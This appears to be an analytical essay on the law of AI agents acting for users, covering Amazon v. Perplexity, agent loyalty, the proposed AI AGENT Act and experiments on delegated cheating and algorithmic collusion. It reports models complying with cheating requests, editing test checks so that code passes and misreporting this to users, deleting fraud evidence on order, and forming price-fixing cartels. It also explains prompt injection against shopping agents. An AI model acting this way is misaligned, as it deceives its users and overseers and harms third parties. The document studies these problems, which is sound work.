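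Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which a system that has won acceptance takes on more tasks with less scrutiny. Utah already allows a system from another company, Nolla Health, to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors must approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. For the next 500 patients, doctors review the system's decisions daily, after it has issued the prescriptions. Acne creams carry little risk, but these patients have no earlier decision by a doctor to rely on, so their consent must also cover the diagnosis and the choice of drug.

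Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the same publication that a state can waive only its own rules. She questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)

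## Shopping agents, permission to enter and loyalty to the user

Doctronic's patients and the state of Utah had both agreed to let software renew prescriptions. An AI agent that shops online may have its user's permission but not the shop's. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the federal Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to consider whether the provider of such an agent breaks anti-hacking law. The user also has to trust the agent to choose in the user's interest and not the provider's. Agency law imposes that duty of loyalty on human agents, but it is much less clear who owes it when the agent is a program.

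### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The browser loads a page from Amazon in the usual way. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction. The browser then carries it out, for example by requesting another page. Amazon's computers exchange data with the user's computer, never directly with Perplexity's.

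The user sets the goal, perhaps to buy running shoes for under $100. Perplexity's servers choose most of the means, such as which search results to open and which buttons to press.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to Amazon, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by AI agents, and Perplexity later resumed it by making Comet's agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser.

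Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time.

Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it was also keeping out a competitor. According to Mondaq, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Competition and security are both plausible motives, and a shop can have a genuine security concern about a rival's software.

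### Permission from the user and from the site

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. As evidence of its loss, Amazon cited the many hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

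The customers had let the Assistant into their own accounts, but on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney held that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission too. JOLT Digest notes that she distinguished sharply between the user's consent and the platform's authorisation. Her injunction would have barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems or creating accounts for them, and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. Chesney had indicated that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

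Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends through Facebook, with the users' agreement, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision as allowing a platform to withdraw a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their login details.

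The judges in that case compared Facebook to a bank. A customer can lend a friend the key to a safe deposit box, but the bank may still turn the friend away if he arrives carrying a shotgun, even if he only wants to fetch the customer's own jewellery. The comparison favours Amazon in the dispute over Comet, because Amazon had refused entry before Perplexity released the browser.

### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

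At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that Comet's users might be doing much the same thing by giving Perplexity a key, after which Perplexity entered Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the three judges overturned the injunction. Smith's opinion began with the wording of the federal act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, so the Assistant could not be the intruder because, however advanced, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Perplexity, as a company, could be, but only if it had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers itself. Smith held that the user had entered, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions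 did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity.

Smith relied on a technical explanation from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. California's law defines access more broadly, but he decided the state claim the same way because it also depends on which person gained access or caused it.

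Smith did not rule on whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, because Amazon's refusal mattered only if Perplexity had entered the site.

He gave less reasoning for distinguishing *Power Ventures*. He wrote that the two cases differed "in several respects" but spelled out only one, that the earlier judges had assumed, without discussing it, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts differed too, because Power Ventures' own systems caused the messages on Facebook, whereas Comet's requests pass through the user's computer. Perplexity had also cited a case about a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. Smith accepted that the Assistant does more, since it moves around the site.

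Smith found further support for his conclusion in the fact that the act is mainly a criminal statute, because courts resolve real ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked it to find running shoes might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. He thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

Smith's test is easy for engineers to follow, but it depends on which computer sends the request, not on who decided to send it. Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, ran its browser on OpenAI's computers. Comet and Operator could buy the same item on the same instruction from a user, but only with Operator would the provider's computers contact the shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers that running an agent on the provider's computers may lead to a different result.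 Smith left open whether a provider could control an agent so closely that the provider itself gains entry.

In the Workday litigation, Judge Lin gave much more weight to who had chosen the criteria for rejecting applicants. A similar approach would have hurt Perplexity, because its servers choose the Assistant's steps. But Lin was applying a law meant to prevent discrimination wherever the decision is made, while Smith was applying one aimed at people who break into computers.

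### Amazon's objections

A department store can ask a personal shopper to leave if it recognises them. Amazon argues that it deserves the same choice and that Perplexity denied it that choice by refusing to identify the Assistant. This complaint does not depend on proof that the Assistant did any damage. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks why the law should not support such a clear refusal by Amazon. He also warns that website owners tend to claim more control than they need, and that ordinary browsing could expose people to liability if every site's preferences had legal force.

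Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts on its own, and quoted Perplexity's statement that it "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon is right that the Assistant does much more than fill in a form. A person using Safari has at least seen the page and decided to buy, whereas a Comet user may see neither the alternatives nor the steps leading to the purchase.

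The evidence of harm was less persuasive. Amazon cited security researchers, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The law firm Bristows wonders in *Agentic AI* whether the judges would have been more receptive if the hearing had come after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack is evidence that AI agents can be dangerous, but not that Comet is.

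On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for powerful AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal was only about whether to stop Perplexity until Chesney decides the lawsuit, so Amazon can try again with fuller evidence of how Perplexity's servers control the Assistant.

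### The users' exposure

If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Amazon's rules on AI agents are addressed to its customers, including those who "allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". On that reading, someone who tells Comet to buy running shoes may be in breach of contract while Perplexity, which designed the Assistant and knew Amazon objected, is not.

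The risk of prosecution seems small. IAPP reads *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, to mean that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the hacking law. Amazon could close the account, but it has little reason to sue customers over their purchases and would struggle to show that a completed sale caused it a loss.

Still, the user has agreed to less than it appears. Someone may be happy to let software click through Amazon's pages without knowing that this breaks Amazon's rules, or that the software does not identify itself to Amazon. Perplexity knew both facts, and a clear warning from the company would let the user decide whether the convenience is worth the risk of losing an account with years of orders and saved payment details.

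Amazon may have other claims against Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists several, including tortious interference and trespass to chattels. Tortious interference can cover a company that knowingly leads someone to break a contract with somebody else. It fits this dispute fairly well, since Amazon told Perplexity in advance that it objected. Trespass to chattels means interfering with another person's movable property, such as a server. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages do not qualify unless they damage the computer system or impair its working, and a few extra shoppers would barely slow Amazon's servers.

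Website owners have won in this way before. hiQ, a data company, persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG helped them avoid being blocked. That makes RMG a closer match to Perplexity than hiQ, which was collecting data for itself.

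### An extra $25

One of Amazon's arguments for the injunction was that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". Smith considered this weak evidence of harm to Amazon. A poor choice would matter more to the customer, who has asked the software to choose and may never see the options it passed over.

Riedl and Desai give an example in which poor selection is deliberate. An AI agent finds an item for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450, because the company that provides the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. If the user had set a $500 limit, either purchase would be within the agent's authority. The order would ordinarily bind the user, and a seller who knew nothing of the user's instructions could keep the $450.

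A human buyer who did this for a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty. The principal could recover the $25 and could usually also claim the commission, even if it exceeded $25. Claiming the commission removes the profit from disloyalty. If the buyer only had to repay losses that the principal noticed, cheating would still be profitable when the losses went unnoticed.

An AI agent's provider receives the commission, so it is the natural defendant. But it owes a legal agent's duty of loyalty only if it agreed to act for the user under the user's control. A travel agency that books through its own software has probably agreed to that. A company that sells subscriptions to a general-purpose assistant can argue that it supplies a tool and the user does the shopping. Smith's ruling partly supports that argument, though he limited the ruling to the hacking laws and expressly did not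 decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

The provider might also disclose in its terms that it receives payments from sellers. Agency law allows a principal to consent to a conflict of interest, but the legal agent must act in good faith and reveal the facts that matter. The user learns very little from a general sentence in a long document. Consent would be meaningful if the provider told the user before the purchase that the same item costs $25 less elsewhere and that the provider earns a commission on the more expensive one, but hardly anyone would then consent.

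### Influences on the agent's choice

A shopping agent can also pick the more expensive item even when its provider has no deal with anyone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online marketplace and had several AI models shop in it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure the effect of each.

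All the models favoured products in the top row, though they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose products the platform endorsed. A marketplace controls both its layout and its endorsements, so it could influence an outside agent without the agent's provider knowing. In another test, an AI system working for a seller made small changes to a product description to suit the models' preferences. Some of these changes substantially increased the seller's share of sales.

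In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied conversations between buyers' and sellers' AI agents. Every model they tested leaned strongly towards the first offer it received, whereas a careful human buyer would wait for a second quote. This bias gave sellers' response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Both studies used simulations, and newer models may behave differently, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. The researchers also measured outside influences on the agents, not whether an agent favours a provider that profits from the sale.

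If an agent pays $450 because the item was in the top row, the user loses the same $25 as if the provider had taken a commission, but the legal claim is different. Favouring the top row is careless rather than disloyal, so the user would have to rely on a duty of care and show that a reasonable shopper would have compared prices. There would also be no commission to recover.

### Refunds for mistaken purchases

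A provider can prevent some bad purchases by having its agent ask before it pays. OpenAI designed Operator to do this, but it bought Fowler's eggs without asking him. People who have approved many correct orders may also approve the next one without reading it, a problem familiar from supervised driving.

The rules on card fraud offer limited help once the money has gone. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. The act defines this as use by another person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Someone who gives an AI agent a card number and tells it to shop has authorised at least some purchases, and a program is not another person. The bank could argue that the cardholder used a tool to make the purchase, just as Comet's users used one to access Amazon.

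The federal rules for debit cards similarly exclude payments by a person the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Lawmakers wrote the rule with a relative or an employee in mind. If banks applied it to software, a customer who shared a login with an AI agent would pay for its mistakes until he told the bank that the agent could no longer use it.

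That leaves the shop's returns policy and the user's contract with the provider. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms limited its total liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the most OpenAI would owe is $240. That would cover Fowler's $31.43, but not a pair of non-refundable flights to the wrong city. To recover any money under these terms, the user would first have to establish that OpenAI was liable.

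### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would give users the right to bring their own AI agents to large websites and would require those agents to be loyal to the user. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, sets out the proposed rules in detail.

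The draft would apply to online services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Each service would have to maintain an interface through which a user's chosen AI agent could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user. The service could charge reasonable fees for heavy traffic, set security standards, and refuse agents that were unregistered or repeatedly helped with fraud. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report its reasons to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and the agent's provider could appeal.

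A Senate bill would require a platform that gives its own AI agent special access to offer competitors equivalent access. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* gives the example of a shopper who sends their own agent to Amazon instead of relying on Alexa, Amazon's assistant. The bill also targets what Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* calls "double agents", assistants that a platform offers to its users but that work for the platform.

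Amazon would lose the power to refuse all outside agents, but it could recognise those that used the interface. This is a sensible compromise between the user's consent and the site's. However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. The bill would give agents a separate interface without settling whether they may keep using the one meant for customers.

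### Duties of the agent and its provider

In its one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office promises that AI agents will "act with a duty of loyalty to their user". Under the draft, an agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must keep records of its actions in real time and show them to the user on request. It may not pass its authority to another company's AI system unless the user has specifically agreed.

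The agent may use personal data only as far as its task reasonably requires. The draft bans using it for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users cannot waive these duties, by accepting terms of service or otherwise, so a provider could not excuse the $450 purchase by mentioning commissions in its terms.

The draft is less clear about who breaks the rule when that purchase happens. It forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but it defines a custodial user agent as software, which gains nothing from a commission paid to the provider. A court would probably read the clause more broadly, and the purchase would conflict with the user's reasonable expectations anyway. But the provider's duty is only to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. The draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider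 where there is a "pattern or practice" of them. A standing deal with a seller would surely count as a pattern, but one careless purchase would not.

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the new interfaces, and the FTC could remove providers that broke the rules. Certification by an independent body would create a presumption that a provider was complying, which the FTC could rebut. When setting a fine, the FTC would count a violation separately for each user affected, so a provider that overcharged a million users by $25 each could face a large fine. The draft also counts people who run an agent purely for their own use as providers, so hobbyists would have to register too, though the FTC could allow registration by self-declaration.

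### Objections to the bill

The ban on secondary uses of data would make it harder to fund a free agent through targeted advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects providers to turn to subscriptions or other fees, which the draft permits. Some users would accept advertising to avoid a monthly charge, but the ban on waivers would prevent that. The case for the ban is that a conflict of interest can do much more harm in an agent with access to someone's email and bank card than in a search page, and that few people read the terms that would disclose the conflict.

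Large platforms complain instead that an interface built for outside agents gives attackers another way in. The security standards and the power to refuse access reduce that risk but do not remove it. Amazon would also have to spend money admitting programs that ignore its advertisements. The draft lets it recover the cost of heavy use, but not the lost advertising revenue.

The bill also does not specify who bears the loss when an authorised agent does something its user did not want. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and books a much more expensive room than the user expected. The hotel has done nothing wrong, the request was vague, and the provider may have taken reasonable measures. The agent's duty to act prudently would help the FTC if such bookings were common, but it does not determine who should reimburse the traveller.

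Prompt injection makes the problem worse. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the AI model follows them as if they came from its user. A dishonest seller could use it to make a loyal agent buy the $450 item or reveal the user's card details. The seller should pay, but it may be anonymous or abroad. The provider can make its agent more resistant to these attacks and the platform can remove the listing, but the user can do very little after handing over the task. Unless a court or the FTC finds the provider or platform at fault, the user may still bear the loss.

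## Experiments on cheating through a machine

Some goals, such as a lower tax bill, can be easier to reach by cheating. A person who lets software choose how to reach such a goal can profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Researchers have tested whether people cheat more when they can delegate in this way, and how readily AI systems cheat on their behalf.

### The die-roll studies

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans to report the results of die rolls. Each participant saw the same ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents for a 6. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

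In Study 1, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

| Who or what reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | about 95% |
| Program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
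| Program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | about 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Study 2 repeated this with 801 people but let those in the three program groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half used the program, whichever kind they were offered, and their honesty was much the same as in Study 1. The dial and the training data attracted no more people than the rules did, though the researchers had expected them to, so there is little sign that people used the program in order to cheat.

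The 15% figure depends on counting only the notch at the accuracy end of the dial as honest, so a participant who chose a middle setting out of uncertainty counted as a partial cheat. The result still held when the researchers analysed the reported totals instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, adds that between a third and a half of the participants who used the dial cheated as much as possible, which confusion is unlikely to explain.

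Participants also could not gain more than 25 cents by cheating, and the money came from a research budget. They knew that the computer had displayed the rolls, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a real die in private. If participants had been less honest to begin with, the fall might have been smaller.

### How human and machine agents responded

In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The researchers gave both sets to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, without revealing which type of agent each set was written for. The human agents could earn five cents for each roll they reported as the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

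Humans and machines nearly always followed honest instructions. When people asked for full cheating, for example by writing "please cheat for the maximum", human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. Delegating to machines could therefore increase cheating even if people asked for it no more often than before.

Study 4 replaced the dice with tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Human agents fully complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with 61% for machines. A preprint by Köbis and colleagues shows what happened in the remaining cases:

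| Response to a request to declare nothing | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

The humans were no more likely than the machines to be fully honest. The main difference was that the humans cheated less than they had been told to, but the Red Cross still received less money than it should have. In the die-roll study, by contrast, about half of the human agents refused to cheat at all.

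The researchers also tested three warnings on four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The mildest reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The second stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest prohibited it "under any circumstances". Each warning appeared either in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

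Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and the other three models with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings. The three newer models, including Llama, mostly stopped only when the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A user who wants to cheat will not add that prohibition, so the deployer would have to anticipate the particular kind of cheating and add the prohibition automatically.

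### Does a vague goal explain the cheating?

Most people like to think of themselves as honest, and Köbis and colleagues think that the dial makes it easier to cheat without giving up that belief. Someone who writes a rule turning every 2 into a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program produce the false reports and later deny having asked for them.

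Participants in Study 3 reported that only about 25% of their written instructions asked for any cheating. That is similar to the rate for explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial, even though written instructions should offer the same cover, since anyone can type "do what you think is best". Participants did not ask machines to cheat on the die rolls significantly more often than they asked humans. In the tax study, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines 82.9%, a small difference.

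Some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it. Independent raters judged 40% of the die-roll instructions dishonest, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating than the writers had acknowledged. This gives the moral-cost explanation some support, but 40% is less than half the rate for the dial.

The dial may also encourage cheating because, unlike a blank text box, it presents "maximize profit" as a normal setting that the designers expect people to use. The people in Study 3 reported rolls themselves and instructed both kinds of agent, so they may have tried to behave consistently across methods, whereas each person in Study 1 used only one.

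The dial was not especially vague either. The program could increase the payment only by reporting false numbers, so "maximize profit" was close to an instruction to lie. Explicit rules offered almost no deniability and still reduced honesty from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected. The studies are strong evidence that the method of giving instructions affects honesty, but much weaker evidence that vagueness is the reason.

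People also distance themselves from selfish acts by having other humans carry them out. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment in which people chose someone to decide how much of their money to share with a stranger, and tended to pick whoever would give the least.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, and groups that delegated were more likely to reach a shared target. One explanation is that people who choose a strategy in advance cannot abandon it in anger when someone else behaves selfishly. That benefit depends on the person choosing the strategy as well as the goal, and users of modern AI agents often choose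 only the goal.

### Tests of newer models

These studies used old models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll study with current models. Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem persists, though it varies greatly between models.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a test in which models received coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Some edited the file that checked their work or wrote a solution designed to satisfy a faulty test. Three models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 72 of them, or 27%. In the rest, a user might have believed that the code worked. Nobody had asked these models to cheat, so the test resembles the situation of an honest person who sets a goal more closely than the die-roll studies do.

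In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers put AI agents in a fictional company whose chief executive ordered them to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. Some refused and tried to get help for an injured employee. Others reasoned explicitly about the crimes and deleted the evidence to protect the firm. Whether an agent obeys an unlawful order therefore depends partly on which model the user has.

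### High prices that nobody requested

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two AI agents set prices for two competing firms, one agent per firm, over 300 rounds. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary business goal, to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could see both firms' past prices but could not communicate, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperation.

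Each unit cost 1 to make. In this market, two firms that compete only for the current round's profit would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times for each of two prompts. With both prompts, prices were above the competitive level of about 1.47.

The prompts differed in only a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were considerably higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. With the first prompt, the firms' combined profits also came close to a monopolist's. A manager who wrote either prompt could reasonably think it harmless.

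The agents' written plans help explain the result. In many of the plans that mentioned price wars, the agent wrote that it wanted to avoid one. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When the sentence was about undercutting the competitor, the agent lowered its price by roughly the same amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, so a firm that cut its price could expect its rival to do the same. Economists have long known that this kind of retaliation can sustain high prices without an agreement.

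Better wording is not an easy remedy. Economic theory predicts more competition if firms care less about future profits, so the researchers told the agents to prefer money sooner. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. Asking a model whether it will collude may not warn a merchant either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* likewise found only a weak relationship between the shortcuts models said they would take and how often they cheated, although it compared just five models.

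In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and prices averaged 1.79. The simulated market was much simpler than a real one because no new firms could enter and production costs never changed, so the result is better evidence that AI agents can reach high prices on their own than of how often this happens in shops. But competition between programs is already common. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found automated repricing widespread on Amazon's marketplace.

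Some models go further when they can send messages. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines and are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in this simulation. A later model, Opus 4.8, declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules", according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

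Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a more recent test in which three models coordinated prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The customers in these simulations were not real, and a model that recognises this may behave differently than it would when running a real shop.

### RealPage and the need for an agreement

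Apartment owners in the United States have used software from RealPage to set rents. The software collected information from competing landlords, including unpublished data, and recommended a rent to each. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that this let landlords coordinate rents instead of competing.

The government settled with RealPage in November 2025. Daniel Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, set out the terms in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in May 2026. RealPage may use rental data only if it is at least twelve months old, and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's continuing case against landlords. In a separate lawsuit by renters, Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed in 2025 to pay $50 million.

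Köbis and colleagues cite RealPage as an algorithm that "engaged in unlawful price fixing", but the government's case against the company was settled without a trial. RealPage is also a poor example of a machine choosing unlawful means by itself, because the allegations concerned a system that people designed to pool competitors' data, and landlords who supplied their data and relied on the results.

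This matters because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement. Glad compares shared pricing software to the hub of a wheel and its customers to the spokes. To prove a cartel, prosecutors must also prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers. In 2024 a court in Seattle let a case against Yardi, another rental software company, proceed on the theory that such an arrangement could be automatically illegal. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

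The two firms in the pricing experiment had no common intermediary (a hub) and no agreement with each other (a rim). Each agent set its prices independently after observing public prices, which a human manager may lawfully do. Customers pay more, but the firms have probably not broken section 1. Finding a human to blame would not fill this gap, because the law does not treat the conduct as a wrong.

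The vending-machine cartels are different because price-fixing requires an agreement. Two shop owners who agreed on a minimum price by email would be committing a crime, but if their AI agents did so unasked, a court would first have to decide whether the owners had agreed to anything. Contract law readily treats a program's deals as its user's, but a conspiracy requires a meeting of minds. Glad looks for intent in a person's decision to feed information into the system and rely on its output. He would ask whether the person knowingly used the system to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. Like the Singapore judges' test for trading programs, this covers an owner who reads the emails and lets the arrangement continue, but perhaps not one who never reads them.

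### What the person setting the goal is guilty of

Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to prepare her tax return and keep the tax as low as possible. The agent leaves out $40,000 of cash sales, which saves her $10,000, and she signs the return. Her guilt depends largely on what she knew.

If she noticed that the cash sales were missing and signed anyway, she acted with intent, even though the omission originated with the software. If she knew that the agent had left income out of a friend's return, realised that it might do the same with hers and signed without checking, she was reckless, meaning that she consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk.

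Wilful blindness lies between the two. Say the tax is so low that she is almost sure some income is missing. The agent offers her a list of everything it left out, and she tells it not to show her. The US Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts treat such a person much like one who knew.

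Criminal tax evasion has to be wilful, so recklessness alone would not normally be enough to convict the café owner. She would still owe the $10,000 with interest, and she could face a civil penalty of 20% ($2,000) if she had been careless, or 75% ($7,500) if the government proved fraud. Hacking also requires intent. Price-fixing requires less knowledge of the law than tax evasion does. According to Glad, prosecutors need to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was a crime, and a lawyer's approval is no defence.

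The die-roll participants who chose "maximize profit" came close to intending to cheat, because the program had no honest way to increase their pay. A merchant who tells an agent to maximise profit is much less able to foresee wrongdoing, because a shop can make a profit honestly in many ways. The same instruction can therefore imply very different degrees of guilt. A court would need to ask whether the person could have expected the agent to reach the goal lawfully, and what they learned once it had started.

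Wilful blindness is a poor fit for ordinary users of AI agents. Traditionally, a person who wanted to stay ignorant had to take steps to do so, such as telling an employee not to put anything in writing. A user of an AI agent may see only the result unless they ask for more, so they can stay ignorant without any deliberate step. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. If the café owner's software had shown her the missing $40,000 before she signed, she could not plausibly have said she did not know.

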